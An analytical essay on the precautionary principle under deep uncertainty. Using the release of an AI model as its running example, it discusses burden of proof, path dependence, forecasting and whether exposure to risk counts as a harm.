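# Precaution and Inaction in Regulating Technologies Whose Risks Cannot Be Estimated

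## What the question asks and what precaution means

The precautionary principle is a family of rules about what governments should do when a technology, substance or activity may cause harm but scientists cannot yet establish whether it will. Versions of it appear in international environmental agreements and European Union law, and people have invoked it over genetically modified crops, hormones in beef, nuclear power and, more recently, artificial intelligence. The versions vary considerably in strength. Most disputes about them are ultimately about what happens to the technology while nobody knows whether it is harmful.

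Suppose a regulator has authority over a new AI model that its developer wants to release next month. Some specialists warn that the model could help people do damage on a very large scale, while others with equally good credentials find this far-fetched. The regulator asks for a probability but gets none that both groups accept. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, describes AI similarly: many experts think a catastrophe is possible, none can estimate the chance with confidence, and the benefits are large but just as hard to estimate.

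When the regulator makes no decision, the law determines what happens. The model is released if developers don't need permission, and stays in the laboratory if they need a licence. "Do nothing" can therefore mean that the regulator does not intervene or that the developer does not proceed, and these are opposite outcomes. A permissive default lets a technology proceed until someone shows sufficient grounds to restrict it, while a restrictive default blocks it until someone shows sufficient grounds to allow it.

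One country can hold both defaults, because each default belongs to a particular law about a particular kind of risk. *Comparing precaution in the United States and Europe* (Wiener and Rogers, 2002) found no general pattern in which side was stricter. In 1993 American regulators approved a synthetic hormone that raises milk yields in cows, and Europe banned it, but the United States was stricter on new drugs and on the danger of mad cow disease in donated blood. The paper disputes a 1999 claim by Pascal Lamy, then the European Union's trade commissioner, that Americans allow a product if nobody has proved a risk, while Europeans withhold authorisation if there is any chance of one.

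Neither allowing a technology nor keeping it off the market is safe by definition. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* discusses nuclear power, which opponents in the early 1990s wanted to stop on precautionary grounds because of accidents and long-lived waste. The OECD asks whether, given what scientists now know about climate change, precaution is still a reason to oppose nuclear power or is now a reason to support it. Keeping a technology off the market can also harm people, though the victims are harder to identify.

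### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In ordinary speech, "risk" covers any unpleasant possibility. The American economist Frank Knight thought this usage hid a real difference. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he kept the word for cases in which somebody knows how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past records, as with fire insurance. An insurer doesn't know whose house will burn next year, but it knows roughly how many will because it has records of many thousands of houses.

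Knight used "uncertainty" for cases in which nobody can assemble such a group, because the situation is "in a high degree unique". A playwright on opening night is in this position. She can list the outcomes (the audience likes the play or does not) and learn something from earlier plays, but they were different plays. Economists now call this Knightian uncertainty. This uncertainty is separate from how likely the harm is. Wiener and Rogers compare death from lightning with death from mobile-phone radiation. Both may be improbable, but there are long records of lightning deaths, while scientists at the time they wrote were unsure whether phones caused brain tumours at all.

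RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which experts or the people affected do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, what the probabilities are, or how to value the outcomes. A sixteen-year-old choosing a profession faces all three problems, since she does not know how the labour market will change over forty years, what the odds are, or what she will care about at fifty. The list of possible outcomes may also be incomplete. Andy Stirling, a scholar of science policy, argues in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology* (2016) that the mistakes made about ozone depletion and mad cow disease were more than badly calculated probabilities, because the mechanisms and outcomes were themselves unexpected.

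Knight conceded that a person facing a single decision acts the same way whether or not the uncertainty is measurable, because people turn their judgment into odds and act on those. The regulator could do this too, deciding that the chance of disaster feels like one in fifty and proceeding from there.

The regulator's difficulty is that she must justify her probability estimate to others. Suppose, for illustration, that release would bring benefits worth $100 million and that the feared accident would cost $10 billion. Release is then worthwhile on average only if the chance of the accident is below 1 in 100, since $100 million is 1 percent of $10 billion. One specialist puts the chance at 1 in 10, for an expected loss of $1 billion, and another puts it at 1 in 10,000, for an expected loss of $1 million. An insurer would consult claims records, but the regulator has none, so the losing side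 can fairly call whichever figure she adopts arbitrary. (Under deep uncertainty, the size of the benefits and of the accident's cost would be in dispute as well.) She needs some other basis for the decision, and people have wanted the precautionary principle to provide it.

### Where the principle comes from

According to Stirling, the idea of precaution began with the first international efforts at environmental protection in the 1970s and reached legal maturity in the 1980s in the *Vorsorgeprinzip* of West German environmental policy (*Vorsorge* means taking care beforehand). From there it spread through a series of environmental conventions and became a general principle of European Community law in the 1990s.

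Two short texts have shaped most later discussion. One is the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992. Under its Principle 15, where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Stirling notes that more states, including the United States, have accepted this formulation than any other.

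Principle 15 applies only when a threat is serious or irreversible and the measure is worth its cost, and states need apply the approach only "according to their capabilities". It rules out a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for delay but leaves other reasons available, so a government may still decline to act because a measure is too expensive or would not work. A country can therefore comply fully with Principle 15 and still permit new technologies by default.

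The other text came out of discontent with that default. In January 1998 thirty-two scientists, lawyers, philosophers, treaty negotiators and activists from the United States, Canada and Europe met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Racine, Wisconsin. According to the organisers' account, the Science & Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), participants objected that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis give new products "the benefit of the doubt". When damage follows, the victims have the hard task of proving what caused it. Under the participants' statement, precautions "should be taken" against an activity's "threats of harm" to people's health or their surroundings, without waiting for science to settle cause and effect, and whoever proposes the activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof".

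The Wingspread statement drops Rio's two main qualifications, that the harm be serious or irreversible and that the measures be cost-effective. The Wingspread participants also called for a look at all the alternatives, "including no action", which most naturally means that the *developer* does not go ahead with the activity. Wiener and Rogers summarize the mildest form of precaution as the claim that uncertainty does not justify inaction, but they mean inaction by the *government*. A reader who misses this difference will mistake a call for restraint for a call for intervention, or the reverse.

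### Three strengths of precaution

Wiener and Rogers cite a count of nineteen interpretations of the principle and reduce them to three main versions. In rising order of strength, and slightly reworded, these are:

1. Uncertainty does not excuse delay. A regulator may not reject a protective measure merely because the evidence is incomplete. This is the position of Principle 15.
2. Uncertainty permits measures. A plausible threat is itself a ground for acting, before anyone has shown how the harm comes about. Wiener and Rogers put the first half of the Wingspread statement here, though its word "should" already leans from permission towards duty.
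3. Uncertainty requires measures and shifts the burden of proof. The activity must wait until its proponent shows that it is safe, or safe enough. The second half of the Wingspread statement points this way.

Writers usually call the first version "weak" and the third "strong". The second gets either label, depending on whether the writer stresses the permission or the duty. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2003) defines the strong form as placing a burden of proof on those who create potential risks and demanding regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. Only this third version is a restrictive default. The other two are compatible with a permissive default, and they differ in how easily a regulator can displace it.

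Critics use this range of meanings to argue that the principle is vacuous on the weak reading and irrational on the strong one, as Steel reports in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. The first criticism has some merit. Decisions never rest on full scientific certainty, as Wiener and Rogers point out, so a rule that a lack of certainty is no excuse for inaction leaves open what to do. But the weak version, as in Principle 15, does answer industries that insist regulation must wait for proof. Stirling lists asbestos, lead in petrol and tobacco among the cases in which established interests made heavily self-serving use of scientific uncertainty.

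The second half of the charge rests largely on the objection that a strong principle forbids every course of action, including inaction. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* treats this as the most serious problem with precaution. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong form because under it firms know they must research the health and environmental risks themselves. Wiener and Rogers allow that shifting the burden of proof may draw information out of the party that can supply it most cheaply, but they worry about how much proof the law then demands.

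### Who must prove, how much, and when

That worry concerns the standard of proof, which people often confuse with the burden of proof. The party with the burden must produce the evidence, and loses if it falls short. The standard is how much evidence is enough. In a criminal trial the prosecution has the burden and the standard is high, while in most civil suits the claimant has the burden and the standard is much lower.

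In a 1980 case about workplace exposure to benzene, the United States Supreme Court addressed both who bears the burden of proof and what standard they must meet. As Wiener and Rogers recount it, the court held that the federal workplace-safety agency could not regulate on conjecture and first had to demonstrate a "significant risk".

The burden and the standard of proof can vary independently, and for the regulator with the AI model the standard may matter as much as the burden. If the law puts the burden on the developer but accepts a short report of the company's own tests, the default is restrictive, yet the model will be out within weeks. The regulator can hold the model back immediately under a permissive default if the law puts the burden on her but lets her block a release on reasonable suspicion. Stirling also considers who pays for the analysis. A law can leave the burden on the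 regulator and still require the developer to fund the tests.

The burden of proof matters more under deep uncertainty. In an ordinary dispute the evidence often favours one side, so the burden matters only in close cases. When the evidence cannot settle the matter, the party with the burden almost always loses, unless the standard of proof is very low. The choice of legal default therefore largely decides the outcome, and it also determines which kind of mistake will be more common. A permissive default lets through some technologies that turn out to be harmful (false negatives), while a restrictive default holds back some that would have been harmless (false positives).

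Governments face a separate choice about when to intervene. They can control a technology before release, through licences, tests and safety standards, or allow its release and make whoever causes harm pay afterwards. The United Nations' Rio Declaration provides for both, with environmental impact assessment of proposed activities in Principle 17 and national laws on liability and compensation in Principle 13. Even under a permissive default, a developer who may release without asking may still face ruinous lawsuits, provided that victims can trace the damage to the product and the developer can pay. Control before release does not have to mean a ban. Stirling's examples of precautionary action include containment, monitoring, labelling and compensation schemes, and Wiener and Rogers consider a rule more precautionary the earlier it takes effect and the more tightly it restricts.

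This leaves the regulator with four questions. The first is what kind of uncertainty she faces. The danger may already be a fact about the finished model that testers have not found, or it may depend on designs, uses and rules that nobody has chosen yet, in which case there is nothing for testers to find. The second is whether the uncertainty is itself a harm or only a reason to look for harms. The third is which default the uncertainty supports. The fourth is what existing regimes, only some of which require approval before sale, already do when the evidence is insufficient. The kind of uncertainty comes first because it determines whether waiting for more evidence could help her.

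## Uncertainty from missing knowledge and uncertainty from an undetermined path

Waiting for more evidence helps the regulator only if the facts in question already exist. Suppose a factory has used a solvent for ten years. At the concentrations in the workshop, it either damages people's kidneys or doesn't, whether or not anyone has studied it. Toxicologists can expose animals to it, measure the workers' kidney function and compare the results with those of similar workers elsewhere. This is missing-knowledge uncertainty because the studies, though they may be slow and sometimes wrong, concern a hazard that already exists.

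The same kind of study is impossible for the solvent that the factory will use in twenty years, even with unlimited money. It may be a chemical that no one has yet synthesised, or the factory may have switched to soap and water. How much of it the workers breathe will depend on ventilation rules that no legislature has debated. This is path uncertainty. The hazard depends on designs, uses and rules that people have yet to choose, so there is no present fact to discover.

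Regulators cannot put a number on the risk in either case. Research can resolve uncertainty from missing knowledge while the product stays out of use, whereas uncertainty from an undetermined path resolves as people make the choices that determine the path. A restrictive default therefore allows time to test an existing product, but if it stops all work on a product that doesn't exist yet, people may learn little about it in the meantime.

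### Indeterminacy, open futures and lock-in

In *Uncertainty and environmental learning* (1992), the British scholar of science Brian Wynne separated several conditions that officials in environmental policy tend to lump together as "risk". He restated them for a conference on precaution in *False Dogmas of Science in Understanding, and Practising, the Precautionary Principle* (2019). His distinction between risk and uncertainty is much like Knight's. Under a third condition, ignorance, analysts do not know some of the important effects, and so do not know what questions to ask.

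Indeterminacy, another of Wynne's conditions, is harder to define because he uses the word both for situations too complex for anyone to control and for findings that hold only in particular circumstances, which experts forget when they apply the findings elsewhere. For example, a laboratory might find a pesticide safe for people who wear gloves and follow the label. Whether it is safe on a farm depends on what the workers do on a hot afternoon, which further laboratory work will not settle. Indeterminacy is therefore broader than path uncertainty, since it also affects products already on sale, but the two overlap wherever the harm depends on what people will do. Wynne complains that officials who admit to uncertainty take it to mean that control will come "once we do more research". That is true of the factory's present solvent but not of its future one.

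Economists have a similar dispute. Davidson (2012) argues in *What Makes Economists So Sure of Themselves, Anyway?* that mainstream theory treats the economy as an immutable reality whose laws human action cannot alter, as astronomers treat the planets. On this view, people may not know what will happen, but the probabilities are already fixed and past records reveal them. Davidson, an American follower of John Maynard Keynes, holds that the future is "transmutable", meaning that people create it by what they do now, often in ways they do not foresee.

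He explains the difference through ergodicity, a property of some random processes. In an ergodic process, the average over one very long history equals the average over many parallel histories at a single moment. For example, one die rolled a million times averages about 3.5, and so do a million dice rolled once. An observer with a long enough record of such a process therefore knows the odds of future outcomes.

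Many processes lack this property. Suppose that two charging plugs, A and B, are equally good. The first buyer tosses a coin, and every later buyer takes the plug with more users because it has more places to charge. Whichever plug wins the toss takes the whole market. A would win in about 500 of a thousand imagined histories, but an observer inside any one history would see A's share at either 100 percent or zero. Economists call this path dependence and associate the idea most closely with Brian Arthur. Early chance events can decide which technology prevails because each adoption makes the next one more likely. Wynne cites research on farming and food that found institutions locked in to one approach after a small, arbitrary early advantage.

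The plugs did not differ in quality, so examining them would not have revealed which one would win. The outcome was undetermined before the first sale, but by the thousandth it was obvious and expensive to change.

The plug example also shows a weakness in Davidson's account. He treats nonergodicity as sufficient for uncertainty in Keynes's sense, where there is no scientific basis for any probability. But anyone who knows how the buyers behave can say before the first sale that the odds are even, although the path is still open. O'Donnell (2016), in *Second contribution to the ENE critique* ("ENE" is the ergodic/nonergodic approach), found "manifold deficiencies" in Davidson's reasoning. In *Third contribution to the ergodic/nonergodic critique* (2016), he built a simple model of ergodicity that lacks many of the properties Davidson's approach ascribes to ergodicity.

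A narrower claim still holds, which is that when people's actions change a process, records of how it used to behave are a poor guide to it. Davidson himself had limited the argument in *Is Probability Theory Relevant for Uncertainty?* (1991), where he separated routine decisions, for which the past may be a good guide, from crucial ones, for which it probably isn't.

New technology is especially hard to forecast because it depends on knowledge that nobody has yet. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, his attack on theories that claim to know where history must go, that nobody can predict the course of history. His reasoning was that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict this growth by scientific methods because we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow. The blog post *Can we predict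 the future course of history?* also quotes his claim to have proved that no "scientific predictor", human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

*Popper and the Course of History*, published by Mises Wire, replies that Popper makes his middle step true by definition. If "future knowledge" means whatever people will know later and do not know now, then nobody has any of it now. It doesn't follow that there will be any, or that nobody can guess its outline. Some people predicted television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to build a set. The reply succeeds logically against Popper's short argument. But the article still accepts that things we do not know now will probably influence history, which is all the regulator needs to assume.

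How much trouble this uncertainty causes depends on the technology. Nordström (2021), in *AI under great uncertainty*, notes that gradual improvements, like those in combustion engines and computer hardware, are fairly predictable. Effects on society, like those of the telephone and the internet, are much harder to predict.

### One AI model and its successor

The regulator's own case contains both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose the fear is that the model awaiting release helps untrained people plan a biological attack. The model exists, so she can run a trial. She recruits 80 volunteers, gives half of them the model, and sets them all a harmless task of comparable difficulty. If 4 of the 40 without the model succeed and 12 of the 40 with it, the model has raised the success rate from 10 to 30 percent. With so few people, the true increase could easily be 17 percentage points higher or lower.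 Four times as many volunteers would halve that margin.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 RAND study in which teams played hostile groups planning a biological attack. Using a language model made little difference to the viability of their plans. The study tested only the models of the time and the uses those teams thought of. Carpenter and colleagues ask whether the same people would later have converged on a deadlier weapon, or found other ways to do massive harm with a model.

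The regulator may not need a trial if the developer has already run one. Often the developer has the knowledge that the regulator lacks, and requiring it to disclose test results costs less than repeating the tests. Testing and disclosure are the natural remedies for uncertainty from missing knowledge, and a restrictive default that lasts until the results arrive has a definite end.

No number of volunteers will help her with the model that the same company releases two generations later, because the company has not yet decided how much computing power to use, what data to train on, which safeguards to build in, or whether to keep the model on its own servers or let anyone download it. Competitors, customers and legislators will make other choices that matter as much. Macgillivray (2024), in *What We Don't Know About AI and What It Means for Policy*, argued that nobody even knew how many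 organisations would be able to build such systems. A leading model then cost more than $100 million to create from scratch, yet one team had adapted a public model for $300 and claimed that the result was not far behind the leading models. Advanced AI might therefore spread widely, as encryption software has, or stay with a few rich organisations, much as nuclear weapons have stayed with a few countries.

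Some uncertainty about the successor falls between the two kinds. Macgillivray recalls that AI systems did no better than chance at adding and subtracting three-digit numbers until they suddenly did much better, and nobody could predict when that would happen. Once the company has chosen the data, computing power and training method, the model's abilities are arguably determined too, but nobody can calculate them. The company can only find out by training the model, which may create the hazard.

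The regulator therefore needs an agreement, before training starts, about what will happen if the result is bad. In a staged commitment, a developer promises to take a specified step before going further if its model shows a specified ability. Carpenter and colleagues cite Holden Karnofsky's proposal for such "if-then" commitments, which are meant to make it easier to shut down a model that shows dangerous capabilities.

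Steering happens earlier and works by making some designs more attractive than others. A government might fund research on safeguards, or make companies liable for harm if they release models without them. The government also has to track which path people are taking, since a plan made for one path may be useless on another. Drawing on past cases of environmental and health damage, the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* recommends long-term monitoring and research into early warnings.

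### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Forecasting an eclipse doesn't affect whether it happens, but a forecast about the successor can change its path, because the people who will decide that path can read the forecast. Suppose the chance of a serious accident is 20 percent without added safeguards and 2 percent with them, and the company will pay for safeguards only if the official forecast is 10 percent or more. Any forecast of 10 percent or more then lowers the chance to 2 percent, and any lower forecast leaves it at 20 percent, so no figure the regulator publishes can be accurate.

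She can avoid this problem by publishing both figures with their conditions, since "20 percent without safeguards, 2 percent with them" is correct whatever the company does. Publishing a single figure also makes it hard to judge forecasters afterwards. If a forecaster warns of a 20 percent chance and no accident follows, the estimate may have been wrong, the accident may have been avoided by luck, or the warning may have led the company to act.

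Forecasts can also bring about what they describe. A company may hurry to build a dangerous system first if it reads that its rivals will soon build one. Davidson mentions a similar idea in finance, that what market participants do today determines future market outcomes, which the investor George Soros calls reflexivity. Publishing a warning about the factory's present solvent may change how much of it the workers breathe, but not how toxic it is.

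### Objections to the distinction

A determinist will say that path uncertainty does not exist. If the present state of the world fixes everything that follows, the engineers' brains and the state of the market already determine the successor's design, and we merely lack the knowledge to predict it. Davidson's position conflicts with this view because it requires people to accept non-determinism, as Olesen (2016) explains in *Was Paul Davidson right in using the ENE-approach?*.

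The regulator can accept determinism and still have no test to order that would resolve her uncertainty. Popper's claim about predictors, if it is sound, covers calculating machines as well as people, so a better computer would not help her. Her own decision is also one of the causes of what happens, and she can't look up whether she will require safeguards while she is deciding. The determinist's argument does have a practical use, though, because some of what looks like path uncertainty from outside may be missing knowledge. If the company already has a written plan for its next two models, for example, she can ask to see it.

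Decision analysts object instead that ordinary probability can handle an open path. They would estimate how likely each path is and how dangerous it is, then combine the two. Say there is a 50 percent chance that the company keeps the successor on its own servers, where the chance of disaster is 1 percent. There is a 30 percent chance that it lets anyone download the model, where the chance of disaster is 10 percent, and a 20 percent chance that it abandons the project, which carries no danger. The overall chance of disaster is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 3.5 percent.

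The arithmetic is correct, and the danger on each path is what the regulator wants to know. Popper's argument allows such figures, since he accepted predictions of what will happen under stated conditions. But the 30 percent is a guess about what the company will do, which depends partly on what the regulator does. If she forbids downloads and the company keeps the model on its servers instead, the total falls to 0.8 percent. The 3.5 percent figure therefore depends on a guess about her own policy as well as on the technology, so using it to choose that policy would be circular.

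The figures for each path are also hard to get, because unbuilt models have no accident records and specialists who disagree about how dangerous today's AI is will disagree about these numbers too. There are usually more than three paths, since ten yes-or-no choices produce 1,024.

Most real cases mix the two kinds of uncertainty. Stirling similarly says that his own categories of incomplete knowledge typically occur together. Laboratories could study the toxicity of PCBs, chemicals once common in electrical equipment, but how many people the chemicals reached depended partly on what happened when the equipment was scrapped. Stirling lists failures of containment at that stage among the things earlier assessments should have considered.

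A finished AI model also involves both kinds of uncertainty. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, borrow a scheme from disaster planning that separates the hazard from exposure (the people and things it could reach) and vulnerability (how easily it would hurt them). In an earthquake zone, planners can count the people and inspect the buildings. With a general-purpose AI model, all three parts remain unclear even after it is finished, because users can apply it to tasks it wasn't trained for. For example, anyone can foresee that somebody will trick a code-writing model into producing malware, but Zanotti and colleagues do not see how to put a probability on this before large-scale release.

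Because some technologies involve both kinds of uncertainty, a regulator can classify individual questions rather than whole technologies. Testers can check whether a finished AI model can write working malware. How many criminals will use it this way depends on its price, who has access and what the police do. Nordström reports a finer classification by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, which separates uncertainty about the state of the world from uncertainty about what is or will be possible. More information might resolve the first kind but will not necessarily reduce the second.

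### When nobody can list the outcomes

In the cases so far, the regulator has known which harms she feared. Sometimes nobody can list the possible harms, and this can happen whether the uncertainty comes from missing knowledge or from an undetermined path.

The ozone layer is the standard example for an existing product. On Wynne's account, officials assessed and approved CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, in the 1960s without knowing that the gases would drift up into the stratosphere or how they would react there. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer. Wynne says NASA's satellites had also recorded it, but the agency's programmers had set a filter that treated changes of that size as false. The chemistry had been a fact all along, but the knowledge was missing in an extreme sense because nobody had thought of the question.

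Wynne also quotes an exchange from a public meeting in London in 2001, where a government commission on biotechnology questioned the chair of the official committee on releases of genetically modified organisms. The commission asked whether it was reasonable for people to worry about "unknown unknowns" in modified plants. The chair asked which unknowns, was told that nobody could specify them in advance, and refused to proceed on "imaginings from some fevered brow". The refusal is partly justified, because an unspecified danger counts equally against every product and so cannot help anyone choose between them. But a warning in 1960 that spray cans would thin the ozone layer would presumably have seemed just as fanciful.

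Carpenter and colleagues think frontier AI has this problem to an unusual degree. When a new drug may damage the liver, doctors already know what liver damage looks like, and mainly need to know how probable it is at a given dose. For frontier AI, they argue, analysts cannot enumerate the relevant events, so there is nothing to attach probabilities to. A standard model in insurance adds up the losses from all the accidents in a period:

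X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of accidents up to time t, and each Z is the loss from one of them. To use the formula, an insurer must know how large the losses might be and how often each size occurs, and therefore roughly what sorts of accident can happen.

Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group describe possible catastrophes in detail before insurance underwriters independently estimate their probabilities and costs. Both groups then repeat the exercise as they learn more. American insurers already do something like this for terrorism. In 2024, an official questionnaire asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The method helps people think of catastrophes they had missed, but nobody can tell how many remain unimagined. If underwriters estimate a total probability of 3 percent for forty scenarios,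 they still have no estimate for a forty-first that nobody has described. Carpenter and colleagues concede that the approach can't eliminate the ambiguity.

Regulators can also look for conditions that make surprises more likely or more damaging. Wynne suggests that surprises become more likely the faster companies try to profit from immature science, and he recommends supporting a variety of technologies so that there are alternatives if one turns out badly. For chemicals, Stirling lists mobility, persistence and a tendency to build up in living things as proxies for possible harm. An AI model that anyone can download is similarly persistent because its developer cannot recall the copies. That is a reason for extra care over such releases, even if nobody can say what might go wrong.

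### Steering the path or leaving it alone

People draw opposite conclusions from the fact that a path is still open. Some want the regulator to influence it. Others want restraint, meaning here that she leaves a permissive default in place and writes no new rules yet. (It does not mean that the developer stops.)

The case for regulating while a technology's path is still open is that people can still change it. Stirling describes technological change as a branching process, in which checking one branch helps another. Opposition to nuclear power favoured renewable energy, and opposition to genetically modified crops favoured marker-assisted breeding, which uses genetic information to choose which plants to cross. Wynne says that research since the 1980s shows that precautionary regulation redirects innovation rather than hindering it. Path dependence strengthens the case for acting early,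 because if the regulator stays out, the first buyer's coin toss will decide whether the plug market settles on A or B.

The case for restraint is that a regulator would be writing rules for a technology that may never arrive. Nordström describes a "pacing problem", in which technology moves so fast that regulations risk being obsolete by the time they take effect. Macgillivray warns that rules aimed at a few large companies will not work if AI models become cheap and plentiful. A rule based on today's designs may also favour the companies that already use them, and so cause the lock-in that the regulator wanted to prevent. The regulator also needs some idea of which direction the technology should take, and new knowledge can change that idea, as in the dispute over nuclear power. This early lack of knowledge is one half of the Collingridge dilemma, that a technology is easiest to control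 when people know least about it.

Macgillivray nonetheless favours regulation, provided that it does not depend on one particular future. His model is the American fuel-economy law of 1975. Congress did not know whether car manufacturers could meet its targets, and it left the methods to the Department of Transportation and the industry. Real-world fuel economy almost doubled by 2022, although the standards did not change from 1985 to 2011. The comparison makes AI policy look somewhat easier than it is, because Congress had a goal it could measure in miles per gallon, and no equivalent measure exists for harms that nobody has identified yet.

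The argument for restraint is therefore strongest against rules that prescribe a design. It is much weaker against duties to report what is under development, test it before release and keep the release reversible, since these make sense for many designs. Even these duties assume a developer whom the regulator can identify and supervise. If anyone can build a dangerous model for a few hundred dollars, the regulator will have to put more of her effort into limiting the damage.

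## The argument that uncertainty is not itself a harm

Suppose the regulator wants to do more than demand reports and tests. She holds the finished AI model back for six months because, she says, nobody knows what it will do. The developer answers that the model has hurt no one, and that her not knowing is a fact about her and not an injury to anybody. In steps, the argument is:

1. The state may restrict an activity only to prevent harm to other people, or to stop someone from wrongfully exposing them to a risk of harm.
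2. Uncertainty is a state of our knowledge, and by itself it sets nobody back.
3. So uncertainty alone does not justify a restriction.

This argument for a permissive default starts from a form of the harm principle, which goes back to John Stuart Mill. Mill thought the state may limit a person's liberty only if their conduct would have harmed others (Bowen 2022, *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*). Joel Feinberg made the weaker claim that preventing harm to others always counts in favour of a criminal law. The argument depends on Mill's stronger claim, because someone who accepts only Feinberg's can think there are other good reasons for a restriction.

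Step 2 seems almost indisputable. On the usual test, which Bowen adopts, an event harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she would have been without it. If toxicologists know nothing about the factory's solvent, the workers may not wear masks, but the solvent is still what damages their kidneys.

The argument therefore depends mostly on step 1, especially its clause about risk. Without that clause, the state could not punish a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone, which few people would accept. But with the clause, the conclusion does not follow from the two steps alone. The developer also has to show that releasing a model of unknown danger does not wrongfully expose people to risk, which is largely what the two sides disagree about.

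### Three claims about uncertainty

People who defend precaution make three claims that are easy to confuse:

- Uncertainty is a harm.
- Uncertainty is a reason to restrict.
- Uncertainty is no reason to put off restricting.

If the developer's argument works, it refutes the claims that uncertainty is a harm and that it is a reason to restrict. It doesn't refute the claim that uncertainty is no excuse for delay, which means only that if something justifies a restriction, gaps in the evidence don't cancel that justification.

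Suppose a regulator receives two letters about an AI model. One writer says that AI is new and anything could happen. The other says that the model gave her working instructions for contaminating a reservoir, though she doesn't know how many people could carry them out. Both are uncertain, but only the second has identified a harm. The regulator can tell the first that uncertainty alone is no reason to hold the model back, and tell the second that the regulator won't wait for an exact number of capable people before acting.

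Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration states only that, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation. A government could therefore accept all of the developer's argument that uncertainty is not itself a harm and still sign the declaration.

Strong precaution is more vulnerable to this argument. A restrictive default can keep a product off the market merely because its maker has not shown that it is safe, and if the developer is right, that is not a good enough reason. Since their statement starts from "threats of harm", the Wingspread participants can reply that the threat justifies the restriction, while the uncertainty only determines who has the burden of proof. The developer's argument then defeats them only when the alleged threat amounts to no more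 than saying that something might go wrong. The argument's three steps don't establish how much evidence a threat requires.

### Whether exposure to risk is a harm

Some philosophers would drop the clause about risk from step 1 because they think exposing a person to risk already harms her. The legal scholar Claire Finkelstein calls this the Risk Harm Thesis. In *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003), she pairs it with a Chance Benefit Thesis, on which a chance of something good is itself a benefit, and treats support for either thesis as support for both. If she is right, and a risk of disaster from an AI model harms the public, then a chance of a cure from the same model benefits the public, and a regulator who holds the model back takes that benefit away.

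Bowen tests the idea on a case in which Shooter creeps into her sleeping housemate's room, points a revolver at her, plays one round of Russian roulette and leaves. No bullet fires, and Shooter never does it again. Everyone agrees that Shooter did something seriously wrong. Bowen asks whether she also made the housemate, whom he calls Target, any worse off.

On Finkelstein's account, the risk Shooter imposed on Target was a harm even though the gun did not fire, because people want not to be at risk and Shooter frustrated that desire. Stephen Perry, a philosopher of law, objected that people can prefer almost anything, including danger, so risk need not frustrate any desire. John Oberdiek, another legal philosopher, saw a problem with appealing instead to what people would want if they knew everything. A fully informed Target would know that the gun was not going to fire, and the risk would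 vanish. Bowen thinks views like Finkelstein's can be defended against both objections. For example, a person can know all the odds before a choice without knowing how it will turn out, so being well informed need not remove the risk.

His own objection is that this desire is for a means. He borrows the case of Dan, who wants snow in the mountains so that he can ski. The snow falls, but Dan never goes. It seems wrong to say the snow did him any good, since he wanted it only for skiing. In the same way, Target wants not to be at risk because she wants not to be shot, and nobody shot her.

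Oberdiek argues instead that risk harms a person by reducing their freedom. A hidden trap takes away the option of stepping on that spot, even if nobody ever walks there. Bowen replies that a baby has no such freedom to lose, yet playing roulette with a baby is clearly wrong. It is also hard to say which option the sleeping Target lost. Bowen concludes that risk is not a harm, or is one only in a small range of cases, and that imposing it must be wrong for some other reason.

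Even if Bowen is right, the developer can't conclude that the regulator must wait for an injury. In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe describes a drunk driver, Beth, who narrowly misses a pedestrian who never notices her. On several plausible accounts, she wrongs him whether or not she also harms him. The clause about wrongful risk in step 1 covers Beth, so a regulator can stop her without settling whether the risk itself is a harm.

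The legal scholar Matthew Adler challenges step 2 in a different way. "Risk" can mean how often harm occurs across many similar cases, which is the frequentist sense, or how likely harm is given someone's evidence, which is the Bayesian sense. *Risk, Death and Harm* (Adler 2003) argues that only Bayesian risk counts as a setback to welfare. On this view, what people have reason to believe can help make someone worse off, so the developer can't dismiss a danger merely because it is "a state of our knowledge". But the evidence presumably has to point towards harm, as when a doctor finds a shadow on a patient's X-ray, and someone with no evidence either way is not in that position.

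In Russian roulette Shooter knows the odds, but the regulator does not. Suppose instead that Shooter finds an old pistol in the attic, has no idea whether it is loaded, points it at Target and pulls the trigger. Her inability to estimate the risk does not excuse her. Now suppose that she hangs curtains in a new fabric whose long-term effects nobody has studied. She can't estimate that risk either, but few people would object. The cases differ because everyone knows how a pistol kills, and because Shooter gains nothing from firing it that could justify the danger. This supports the developer's conclusion that uncertainty *alone* is not enough, but that conclusion offers little help to a developer whose own testers have described how the model could get people killed.

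### Uninjured plaintiffs and the costs of not knowing

American courts have to decide whether people who were exposed to a risk but came to no harm have a claim. Under the traditional law of negligence they do not, even if the risk was foreseeable and unreasonable. Adar and Ronen Perry (2022) describe this rule and argue against it in *Negligence Without Harm*. Plaintiffs have also been testing it in court. In *The Uninjured Plaintiff* (2020), the defence lawyers Peisch and Matloff warned their colleagues to prepare for claims that don't fit the traditional requirements.

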